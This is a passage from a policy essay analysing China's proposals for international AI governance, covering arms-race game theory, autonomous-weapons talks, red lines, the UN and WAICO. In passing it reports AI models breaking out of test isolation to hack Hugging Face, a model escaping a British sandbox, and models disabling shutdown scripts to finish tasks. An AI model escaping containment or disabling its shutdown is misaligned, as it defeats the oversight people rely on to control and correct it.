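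Qing Yuan's warning about human survival also depends on a forecast that AI will improve itself rapidly and acquire its own goals as it does so. Chinese developers are working on self-improvement, and jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Whether such a model would also develop dangerous goals is still a matter of judgement, and Qing Yuan cites no case or experiment that would help settle it.

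### Whether competition erodes safety

People inside the leading companies have described the pressure. By 4 August 2026, 1,346 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had signed a petition asking the American government to pursue international cooperation to control the pace of automated AI research, according to Yu Gu (2026), in *AI越狱、硅谷慌了，人类到底在害怕什么？*. The request suggests they doubted their employers could hold back alone. According to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that progress "should be slower" and that no amount of "American competitive pressure" justified recklessness.

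Chinese officials make a similar accusation about the military use of AI. Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, objected to countries using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance". He said that letting algorithms decide who lives and dies risked "technological runaway", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. He was criticising the United States and did not mention China's own military AI.

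Zhong Yan overstates the case in treating the break-in at Hugging Face as proof that America's market-led policy and low attention to safety can cause AI to go out of control. By Zhong Yan's own account, OpenAI's researchers had loosened the restrictions on the models to find out how well the models could hack, which a safety team needs to know. The isolation around the test then failed. Competition may have made the researchers hurry, but Zhong Yan gives no evidence that it did. A Chinese model escaped a British sandbox the following month, so American policy can't be the whole explanation.

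Safety can also be good for business. Ding's own comparison implies this, since a driver who trusts the brakes can go faster. A company whose agents damage its customers' systems will lose customers, so it has a strong reason to prevent such damage. But this incentive is weakest for rare disasters that mostly harm outsiders, because a developer that would bear only a small part of the damage has less reason to pay to prevent it, especially if a rival doesn't. The premise is therefore most plausible for the severe failures that worry Qing Yuan, although the petition and Altman's remarks do not measure how much safety work competition has displaced.

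### Whether domestic law would be enough

Qing Yuan gives two main examples of failures that crossed borders in 2026. Criminals used AI to attack water and power systems in several cities, and investigators traced the attacks to more than one country. Flaws in widely used open-source models also harmed companies in dozens of countries. The essay does not name the cities, companies or models, so the examples are hard to check. They also concern criminals and faulty software rather than AI escaping human control, though an AI agent that escaped onto the internet could cross borders by the same routes.

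One objection is that each country could regulate its own developers. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) imagines Xi giving Trump roughly this answer to a request for a slowdown, saying that if American AI is spinning out of control, Trump should do something about it. The United States could require better isolation during tests now, without China's agreement. Few companies can build frontier models, and each is within some government's jurisdiction.

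However, domestic law protects a country only from its own developers. Singer (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain* that a model that helps terrorists is equally dangerous whether it comes from San Francisco or Hangzhou. Experts at the 2025 Shanghai conference also called single-country governance insufficient, according to China Daily's *Global efforts on AI governance stressed* (2025).

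Good laws in both countries would deal with much of this without a treaty. The case for an international rule therefore depends heavily on the premise about competition. Fear of losing ground to the other could keep each government from passing a strict enough law, even though both would be safer if both did.

### Weak rules and fragmented rules

Weakness and fragmentation are different, though Li and Qing Yuan treat them as parts of the same problem. Two countries with strict but incompatible laws would have a fragmented system that might still be quite safe, while an empty declaration signed by every country would create a unified system that did nothing.

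The evidence that global rules are weak is fairly strong. Qing Yuan writes that countries agree on broad principles, such as putting people first, but get stuck turning them into technical standards and laws. The United States has struggled to do this even at home. The safety agreement the White House reached with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies on 29 September 2026 is voluntary, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

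Qing Yuan's best example of fragmentation is the reporting of software flaws. Countries disagree about which flaws companies should report, how serious a flaw must be before someone acts, and what to disclose. Qing Yuan blames these differences for delays in containing the damage from the open-source flaws in 2026. Similar delays could happen with loss of control. A laboratory might discover that its model disables shutdown scripts and tell its own regulator, while companies abroad go on running the model.

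But a variety of rules has advantages, particularly when nobody knows which ones work. Hu describes legal duties in the European Union, independent testing in Britain, government evaluations in the United States and safety frameworks at leading companies, and says that everyone is still trying to identify the right risk thresholds. Governments can learn more from several attempts than from one, and they may copy another government's rule once they see it working.

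Qing Yuan partly accepts this objection. The essay says that there is no mature experience of AI governance to copy and defends each state's right to choose its own model, whereas Li presented differences in regulatory philosophy as part of the problem. The two positions are compatible only if countries agree on a few essential rules and differ on the rest.

Countries could answer the argument for regulatory competition by sharing a minimum standard for the most dangerous behaviour and competing over everything else. Experiments with rules are useful when failures are small and other governments can observe them, but much less useful when developers can move to the most lenient country or a single failure could harm everyone. Qing Yuan's combination of red lines and national flexibility has roughly this form, but the red lines are unspecified. A group of scientists that included Andrew Yao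 and Geoffrey Hinton had been more specific in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Geopolitechs, they called for verifiable global red lines and an international body to coordinate testing, though they were not speaking for any government.

### Whether common rules would change conduct

This premise has the least support. Ding's only evidence was the UN's record on nuclear safety and biosecurity, and that record is mixed. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after it joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors. Nuclear inspectors have done better, but they can measure uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make, whereas a trained model is a file that someone can copy in hours.

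Cheating is the more serious worry. If careful states obey a rule and reckless ones ignore it, the rule could give the lead to the people least likely to use it safely. The rule would also do little to stop criminals. The best reply is that a rule doesn't have to bind everyone to be useful. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, so an agreement that changed the behaviour of a few large developers would cover most of the new danger. Criminals mostly use models that someone else has trained. This reply gets weaker as powerful open-weight models spread, because a rule for developers can't control what people do with a model they have already downloaded.

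Rules can also lock in the wrong methods. A treaty based on the safety concerns of a few years ago might have concentrated on stopping chatbots from producing harmful text. Hu says the risk has since shifted towards what agents do, and TC260 has had to revise its framework every year. Singer similarly says that a diplomatic agreement limited to what both sides can accept today could become obsolete as the technology changes, though he thinks doing nothing would be even worse.

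A rule that bans specific conduct should last longer than one that prescribes a particular test, because governments could update the tests without renegotiating the rule. States might still not comply, since that depends on what each expects to gain by developing AI faster than the others.

### An illustrative race between two states

A simple game with invented numbers shows how much depends on those expectations. Two states each choose whether to develop AI carefully or fast, without knowing the other's choice. Each cell of the table lists state A's payoff first, then state B's, and a higher payoff is better.

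| Choices | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A fast, B careful | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| A careful, B fast | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Both fast | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the first game, each state does better by going fast, whatever the other does. If B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. B faces the same choice, so both go fast and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful does not solve it, because each state gains by breaking the promise.

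Suppose the states agree on a rule against going fast. A state that breaks it faces a penalty *p* if others detect the breach, which happens with probability *q*, so the expected penalty is *qp*. Going fast then yields 4 − *qp* against a careful rival and 2 − *qp* against a fast one, compared with 3 and 1 for being careful. Being careful is better in both cases only if *qp* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 4, the chance of detection must be above 25%. If the chance of detection is only 10%, the penalty must be above 10.

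No world court could reliably impose such a penalty on China or the United States. The penalty would more likely be trade restrictions, or the other state abandoning the agreement and racing too. The calculation also assumes no false accusations, so the means of detecting a breach matter as much as the size of the penalty.

The second game lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 and raises the payoff for joint care from 3 to 4. A state that expects the other to be careful should now be careful too, since that yields 4 rather than 3, but a state that expects the other to race should still race, since that yields 2 rather than 1. Joint care and joint racing are both stable, and which of them the states reach depends on trust.

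If A thinks there is a probability *r* that B will be careful, being careful gives A an average payoff of 1 + 3*r* and going fast gives 2 + *r*, so being careful is better when *r* is above one half. Each state only has to think that the other is more likely than not to be careful, and to know that the other thinks the same. Shared test results, early warnings about accidents or visits to laboratories might create enough trust, even without a penalty.

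The first game could turn into the second if governments believed that racing alone is dangerous for the racer. A government that expects to control whatever it builds sees more to gain from building it first than one that fears losing control of its own system. Both governments have to believe this, though. If A has the payoffs of the first game and B has those of the second, A goes fast whatever B does, B expects this and goes fast too, and they end up with 2 each.

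Qing Yuan's proposals mostly assume the second game. They rely on communication, joint projects and trust built up gradually, and include no penalties. On this view, American export controls are harmful partly because they destroy the trust that cooperation needs. Ding's demand for "strong and effective rules" fits the first game better, since countries would hardly need strong rules if reassurance were enough. Guo's statement fits either game.

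American arguments often mix the two games. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears this reasoning: America must slow down, it can't unless China does, China won't, and so America can't. In the first two steps, America is willing to be careful if China is, as in the second game. In the third, China is assumed to race whatever America does, as in the first game. If Chinese officials assume the same about America, both countries will race even though each would prefer not to.

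Amodei argued that America could slow down only as far as its lead over China allowed, so he wanted export controls to preserve that lead. His plan assumes China would race if it could, and tries to make racing less rewarding rather than relying on penalties or trust. In editorials that Sheehan and Zhuang describe, the *Global Times* and *China Daily* portrayed the plan as a way to hold China back and then write the rules without it. Amodei presented the controls as a way to make caution possible, but to Beijing they looked like an attempt to win the race.

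Columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing is more immediately worried about people using AI to tear society apart than about runaway models. China can do a good deal about such misuse through its own laws, whatever the United States decides. If she is right, Beijing has strong reasons to regulate AI at home but weaker ones to accept burdensome international limits on runaway models. Singer observes that the two governments do not yet agree on which risks are most serious, so neither can be confident about how the other sees the strategic situation.

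## What "binding" means, and how far China asks for it

Ding Xuexiang asked for "strong and effective rules" without saying whether they should be legally binding. Governments use "rules" for both treaties with inspectors and engineering standards that a company can ignore, so a leader can sincerely call for rules while accepting few obligations.

A treaty binds only the states that have consented to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it. Treaties differ in what happens to a state that breaks them, and many international commitments aren't treaties. The table lists types of commitment from legally strongest to weakest, each with an example from outside AI.

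| Type of commitment | Example | What a state faces if it breaks or ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty duty with enforcement | Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 | Inspections, loss of voting rights, referral to the UN |
| Treaty duty without enforcement | Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, 1995 | Protests that it has broken the law, but no inspectors |
| Treaty that only founds an organisation | Statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency, 2009 | Trouble over unpaid dues, but no duty to build a wind farm |
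| Political pledge | Barack Obama and Xi's 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking | Embarrassment or retaliation, but no breach of law |
| Technical standard | International dimensions for shipping containers | Containers that don't fit other people's ships |

Legal strength is a poor guide to how well a commitment works. The Chemical Weapons Convention is binding, but its members did not suspend Syria's vote for using chemical weapons until 2021, a mild penalty that came years after the worst attacks. The hacking pledge had no legal force, yet Chinese intrusions into American companies seem to have fallen for a time, though American officials later accused China of starting again. Almost every shipper uses standard containers, even though nobody has to.

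Containers are an easy case, though, because each company gains by matching the others. AI safety testing is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because a test takes time and money, and a developer that skips it may get ahead of one that doesn't. A standard alone does little to change that, but it can do more once governments write it into law. Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. China's requests for AI standards therefore deserve more attention than their legal status suggests.

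### The 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. A foreign ministry spokesperson said it drew up "blueprints" for international discussion and rule-making (Xinhua, *China launches initiative to address universal concerns over AI development*, 2023). China's ambassador to the UN then sent the text to the Secretary-General with a covering letter (China's Permanent Mission to the UN, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). This gave the text a wider audience but no legal force.

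Almost every proposal in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses the word "should". The ministry says countries should share information, test AI according to its level of risk, and develop frameworks, norms and standards "based on broad consensus". It also wants AI to remain under human control at all times, but it asks this of research and development organisations rather than states.

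Some of the wording would make a strict treaty harder to reach. The ministry recommends a "gradual approach" and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". It is firmer about what it opposes, including using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs and using "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt supply chains. The last point is evidently a complaint about American export controls.

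The most ambitious proposal comes at the end, where the ministry supports UN discussions on creating "an international institution to govern AI". Such an institution could have real powers, but the ministry supports only the discussions and doesn't say what the institution could require a state to do.

The Initiative ranks below a political pledge between states because it is one government's proposal, and other governments promised nothing by receiving it. It consists mostly of norms and standards.

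The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is more practical. Most of its thirteen points, in Geopolitechs' translation, concern growth: data centres, training data, open-source software, industrial uses and help for developing countries. China wants national standards bodies to work through the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Their standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

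Two of the plan's proposals could become quite demanding. It recommends sharing information about threats, which might alert a regulator in one country to a dangerous model in another. It also suggests that countries recognise each other's platforms for safety testing, which would be hard to do without agreeing on what a good test is. But the plan's typical verbs are "promote", "encourage" and "explore", and it sets no deadline for either proposal and no way of checking who has carried it out.

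Neither document contains a request for a legally binding instrument on civilian AI or on frontier models, and Xi did not mention a treaty when he called for a "consensus-based" framework in July 2026. He listed a UN resolution, two cooperation plans and the new organisation in Shanghai as China's contributions to global AI governance, but no draft agreement that would limit what states or developers may do. A request for a binding instrument would most likely appear in these three texts, though a less prominent document, such as a submission to a UN consultation, could still contain one.

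China proposed a treaty text when it wanted binding rules for outer space, but it has produced nothing comparable for AI. In 2008 China and Russia put a draft ban on weapons in space before the UN's disarmament conference in Geneva, and in December 2025 the General Assembly again urged states to start work on an updated version, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. A request for binding law can also suit the state that makes it. American officials objected that the space draft had no means of verification and did not cover missiles fired from the ground at satellites, a weapon China had tested in 2007.

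There is a reasonable case for starting with weak commitments and strengthening them later. In 1985 governments adopted a convention on the ozone layer that required little beyond research and cooperation, and two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-depleting chemicals. China could have a similar sequence in mind when it recommends a gradual approach. A binding AI treaty would also have a precedent, since the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, opened one for signature in 2024. However, the legal language in China's main texts on AI did not grow stronger between 2023 and 2026, even though its warnings did.

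Xi's word "consensus-based" leaves the legal form open, because states can adopt either a treaty or a declaration by consensus. It does imply that nobody should impose rules on a major state that objects. In practice, one state that keeps objecting can hold up all the others, as has already happened in the talks on autonomous weapons.

### China's two papers on autonomous weapons

China has come closer to asking for binding law on weapons than on any other use of AI. The UN defines an autonomous weapon system as one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Governments have discussed limits on such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that lets them add protocols on particular arms.

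The protocol on blinding lasers is one of these. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, cites it as proof that states can ban a weapon before it spreads. The ban required China to give something up, because its state arms company Norinco was marketing a portable blinding laser in 1995, the year governments adopted the protocol. China joined three years later. In 2016 Chinese diplomats suggested a similar protocol for autonomous weapons.

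In April 2018, China's delegation in Geneva said it wanted to negotiate a short protocol against fully autonomous lethal weapons. It would have banned only their use, leaving states free to develop and build them. China's position paper that month gave the weapons five basic characteristics:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
2. Autonomy: no person intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
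3. Impossibility of termination: once someone has started it, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims whatever the conditions, the situation or the target.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities beyond what people expected.

A second Chinese paper, in 2022, used the same five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" weapons and proposed that states prohibit them. It also introduced a category of "acceptable" weapons, which may be highly autonomous as long as people keep control of them, can suspend them at any time and use them according to the laws of war, for example by distinguishing soldiers from civilians.

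Evolution and impossibility of termination are close to what Apollo Research calls "strict" loss of control. China's proposal could therefore be read as a binding ban on weapons that escape human control. China doesn't request such a ban in its general AI texts.

Critics reply that almost no weapon has all five characteristics. An army has little use for a weapon that it can't stop and that is as likely to kill its own soldiers as the enemy's. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would add little protection against them. A drone that finds, selects and kills people by itself would remain acceptable if its software did not learn during the mission and its operator had an abort button, even if there would be no time to use it.

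Some weapons seem to belong in neither category. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator, and engineers have designed some drones to complete the attack alone if that happens. Such a drone isn't acceptable by China's test, because nobody can suspend it once the link is cut, but it isn't unacceptable either, because it aims at a particular target.

The Red Cross has also proposed two categories, but its forbidden category is much broader. The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, along with all those designed to attack people, and regulate the rest. The drone that searches for people would be illegal under this proposal even with an abort button.

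China's narrow definition is less fanciful than it was in 2018. TC260's framework now describes models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task. A weapon running on such a model might become impossible to stop even if its designers had given it an off switch. The Chinese papers don't make clear whether "impossible to terminate" refers to a weapon's design or its behaviour. If it refers to behaviour, the ban would cover more weapons, but a state could hardly know in advance which of its weapons were illegal.

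### China's votes and the Geneva decision

Chinese diplomats have sometimes spoken as if they wanted a far wider ban. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that the world must "ensure that autonomous machine killing does not occur", according to MIRI. He also wanted people to be able to press a "stop button" at critical moments. But a few months later China abstained when a General Assembly committee voted on a resolution that stressed the urgency of dealing with autonomous weapons and asked the Secretary-General to report on governments' views. The committee approved it by 164 votes to 5, with eight abstentions, according to the United Nations.

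China abstained again in December 2025, when the General Assembly voted 164 to 6 for a resolution that called on CCW members to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban, called the text modest in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and regretted that it did not reflect most countries' wish to start negotiating at once. In both years, China declined to support something much weaker than the protocol it had said it wanted in 2018.

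An abstention may reflect doubts about the forum rather than the goal. General Assembly resolutions pass by majority vote, while the CCW decides by consensus, so China can't be outvoted there. Consensus can slow negotiations, but major powers may stay out of a treaty made without it. In the 1990s, governments tired of the CCW's slow progress on landmines negotiated a complete ban elsewhere, and China, Russia and the United States have never joined it. A treaty on frontier AI negotiated this way could be strict, but without China and the United States it wouldn't cover most of the companies that matter.

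The United States has moved further from binding rules than China has. According to the United Nations, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024. The United States joined the opponents a year later. It also opposed a broader resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's worry about "centralized control over a critical technology". China was not among the five states that opposed the military AI resolution or the five that abstained.

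On 4 September 2026, the CCW expert group adopted a report on three years of work by consensus, as its chair later told a preparatory meeting transcribed by the United Nations. China must therefore at least have let the report pass. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country led the talks, announced an agreement among 128 states, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). But the group's instructions, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), were to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so governments could agree on what it might contain without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

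In November, states argued over binding rules on autonomous weapons. Fifty of them, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, had asked for a strict timetable, with 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Britain did not back them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. The United States preferred voluntary norms and wanted to leave controls largely to individual countries. Russia maintained that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, also lists Israel as an opponent and says about 100 countries favour binding rules.

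At the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). The attempt to agree on treaty negotiations failed just before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November, after an all-night session (Bot Mutiny, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections*, 2026). The conference instead asked the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether the instrument should be binding after it is drafted, Jurist reports.

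Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome of UN talks on AI weapons a "significant achievement" but admitted that it could also be seen as disappointing, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

News reports name Russia, the United States and Israel, but not China, as the main opponents of a treaty mandate. This counts slightly in China's favour. Under the consensus rule, a single objection can block a mandate, and Russia had already objected, so China did not need to reveal what it would refuse. China's position would face a harder test if Russia and the United States dropped their opposition and the draft covered weapons that China's own armed forces wanted.

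### Human control of nuclear weapons

China's clearest commitment on military AI is a political pledge. When Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A promise from Xi carries as much political authority as China can give. But the statement created no legal duty and no way to verify compliance, and it did not define human control.

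It was also narrow. MIRI summarises it as an agreement not to give AI control of nuclear weapons, but the leaders referred only to the decision to use them. AI could still interpret the satellite and radar data a president relies on. A president with only a few minutes to decide and only a computer's assessment to go on would formally control the decision but have little chance to question the assessment.

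The promise probably required little change from either country, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles. It may be most useful as a basis for further agreements, and the two countries addressed military decisions again in an understanding in November 2026.

Nuclear powers seem more willing to promise human control of nuclear weapons than to accept a demand for it. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. According to the United Nations, the vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution, although in 2022 they had jointly promised to keep people in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. China did not vote against it.

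### The scientists' red lines

Scientists have asked for much firmer rules on frontier AI than any of these governments, and some of the most prominent are Chinese. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading researchers from China and Western countries since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, unduly increase its own power and influence, or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. It also should not carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines. The signatories included Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

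Investigators could check for violations of most of these lines, although they might argue for a long time about whether a model had increased its power "unduly". TC260's latest framework describes several of the same behaviours, but as risks for developers to manage. A red line would forbid them even if a developer believed it had them under control.

The dialogue's Shanghai statement of July 2025 was more detailed about procedure. According to Geopolitechs, the scientists wanted developers to test models thoroughly before deployment, both internally and through third parties, using simulated attacks. If a model passed a critical threshold, such as the ability to help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, the developer should disclose the risk to the government. The scientists' proposed international body would bring national AI safety agencies together to share information and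 standardise tests. As summarised, the proposal would help detect breaches but includes no penalty for states that ignore the red lines.

Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN in September 2025. According to Caixin Global's *Humanity’s Fate Can’t Be Entrusted to Algorithms* (2025), more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with mechanisms to enforce them. The campaign gave examples of red lines but left governments to choose them. Such an agreement would be at or near the top of the table, beside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

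The campaign's deadline is easy to confuse with one set by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, which appears to apply only to a treaty on autonomous weapons. Caixin Global reports that he urged countries to conclude a binding treaty on AI governance by the end of 2026, but ABC News ties that deadline specifically to autonomous weapons, which fits what he has been requesting since 2023.

Governments will almost certainly miss both deadlines. In early December 2026 they had no international agreement on red lines for frontier models, and the Geneva mandate covers only weapons and runs until 2028. The campaign allowed about fifteen months for an agreement, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate, so a missed date is weak evidence that governments reject the idea. Xi's speech in Shanghai, ten months after the campaign began, is stronger evidence. He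 endorsed neither the campaign's deadline nor any specific red line, although Chinese scientists had by then been proposing red lines for more than two years.

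## Who should write the rules: the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese leaders have been clearer about who should write international AI rules than about what those rules should require. They want every state to have an equal say, the UN to be the main place for reaching agreement, and help for developing countries to be a goal alongside safety. In July 2026 China also launched its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, has not joined.

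### How China's principles affect strong rules

Sovereign equality means that no state has legal authority over another, whatever their size. China's 2023 Initiative applied this to AI by claiming equal rights for all countries to develop and use the technology. The principle also comes first in the Global Governance Initiative, a wider set of proposals that Xi announced in September 2025. A country such as Laos would gain from an equal say because it has no frontier AI developer and no seat at the G7, the group of rich democracies that wrote some of the earliest guidelines for AI companies. Governments are also more likely to follow rules they helped write.

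But sovereignty makes it harder to check whether anyone obeys the rules. Inspectors need a state's permission to examine a model in a data centre on its territory, and a state that treats sovereignty as a right to refuse can turn them away. States can consent to inspections in advance, as China did when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Sovereignty therefore doesn't rule out a strict agreement, but China would have to accept each kind of check beforehand.

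China's preference for the UN has a similar double effect. Each of the General Assembly's 193 members has one vote, and developing countries hold a large majority, so rules made there would have more legitimacy than rules made by any small group of states. However, the Assembly's resolutions on AI are only recommendations. The Security Council can impose legal duties, but China is one of five members with a veto. States can also negotiate a treaty under the UN. None of these routes could bind China or the United States against its will.

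A UN-centred system would also leave out Taiwan, which Beijing claims, because it has no UN seat, although its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. The approach has support in China beyond the foreign ministry. A committee of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of the cyberspace regulator's annual gathering in Wuzhen, has made a similar proposal, though the committee can't commit the government.

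Helping countries develop AI can also support safety, because a government needs some expertise of its own before it can enforce any rule. A regulator with no engineers can't tell whether a model's shutdown control works and has to take the developer's word for it. Training could make strong rules more practical, as long as it produces people who can test AI as well as people who can use it. But governments can cite a right to development against almost any limit. For example, a ban on releasing the weights of certain dangerous models would hurt countries that rely on free models, and China could oppose it on their behalf while protecting its own companies.

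Respect for differing national systems protects useful experiments. It also protects Chinese censorship, because no foreign government could use an AI agreement to object to limits on what Chinese chatbots can discuss. A short list of forbidden behaviours could be compatible with this principle, because a model that disables its own shutdown script is a problem under any political system. A common licensing law for AI companies would be much harder to reconcile with it.

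Xi's objection to "overstretching" national security is presumably aimed at American export controls. It also has some bearing on safety, since governments that treat everything about AI as a military secret can't compare test results or warn each other about accidents. But many of the tools for enforcing a strict rule are security controls, such as tracking chips or keeping a dangerous model's weights from going abroad. China also defines security broadly at home, where its official doctrine covers culture, food and AI as well as defence. In DigiChina's forum, Rebecca Arcesati mentions media reports that China may restrict access to some of its own open models. She says it is unclear whether the motive would be fear of misaligned AI or a wish to keep technology and know-how from leaking.

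### Resolutions, a scientific panel and a dialogue

The United States proposed the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, which the Assembly adopted in March 2024. The resolution encouraged states to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and called on them not to use any that can't comply with international human rights law. China's resolution followed in July and asked for more help for developing countries with training and technology. It also asked for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, a phrase that Chinese diplomats could easily cite against export controls.

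Each power co-sponsored the other's resolution, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. Neither resolution covers military AI. The agreement was genuine, but neither government had to change anything at home to support the other's text.

In August 2025 the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, again without a vote. It created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. Iraq spoke for the "Group of 77 and China", the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. Its representative asked for developing countries to take a full part in shaping AI governance and named sovereignty, fairness and transparency as guiding principles, Xinhua reported. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, also emphasised the benefits for developing countries.

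The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members. The United States, which rejects UN control over AI, and Paraguay voted against.

The panel published its preliminary report in July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) says the report found that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The report also warned that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. This is much the same as the first premise of China's argument about weak rules, and it comes from a more independent source than a Party journal. But the panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise its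 work.

Another of the panel's findings supports China's complaint about exclusion. The panel traced the gap between rich and poor countries to their unequal capacity to influence how AI develops. That capacity also depends on infrastructure, skilled people and competent public services, so giving a country access to a chatbot would not close the gap.

The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with all 193 member states invited along with companies, researchers and campaigners. Its four themes were the opportunities of AI, the divide between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and human oversight. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions over the previous six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

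That ranking is good evidence that China's emphasis on development reflects what many governments want, but weaker evidence that those governments care little about safety. Most of them have no frontier developer to regulate, and the UN can offer them training much more easily than it can make an American or Chinese company change a model. A health ministry in a poor country might reasonably ask the UN for engineers and still worry that AI agents could harm its hospitals.

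The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The European Commission's Roberto Viola asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. China's contribution in Geneva that week included a testing proposal, which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched at a neighbouring summit of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency. The academy called on organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and their capacity for evaluating large AI models.

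This proposal has more to do with loss of control than most of China's diplomacy, because the academy already tests models for deception and has found some that would attack real systems. Shared benchmarks would let a regulator in one country understand a warning from another. They would also raise difficult questions about who should see the most dangerous test results, because a detailed account of how a model escapes its restrictions can help others reproduce the escape.

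China calls the UN the main channel for AI governance, but the UN's role is still fragile. The scientific panel has a three-year remit but makes no recommendations, and the Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Some participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised saw the Geneva talks as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and worried about the UN's coming change of leadership.

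### WAICO's founding agreement

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the WAICO agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. *WAICO emerges* (Hárs, 2026) calls WAICO the first international organisation covering AI. That is fair if it means the first founded by treaty. The Global Partnership on AI, which began among mostly Western governments, is older but is not based on a treaty.

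The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, describes more practical functions: harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

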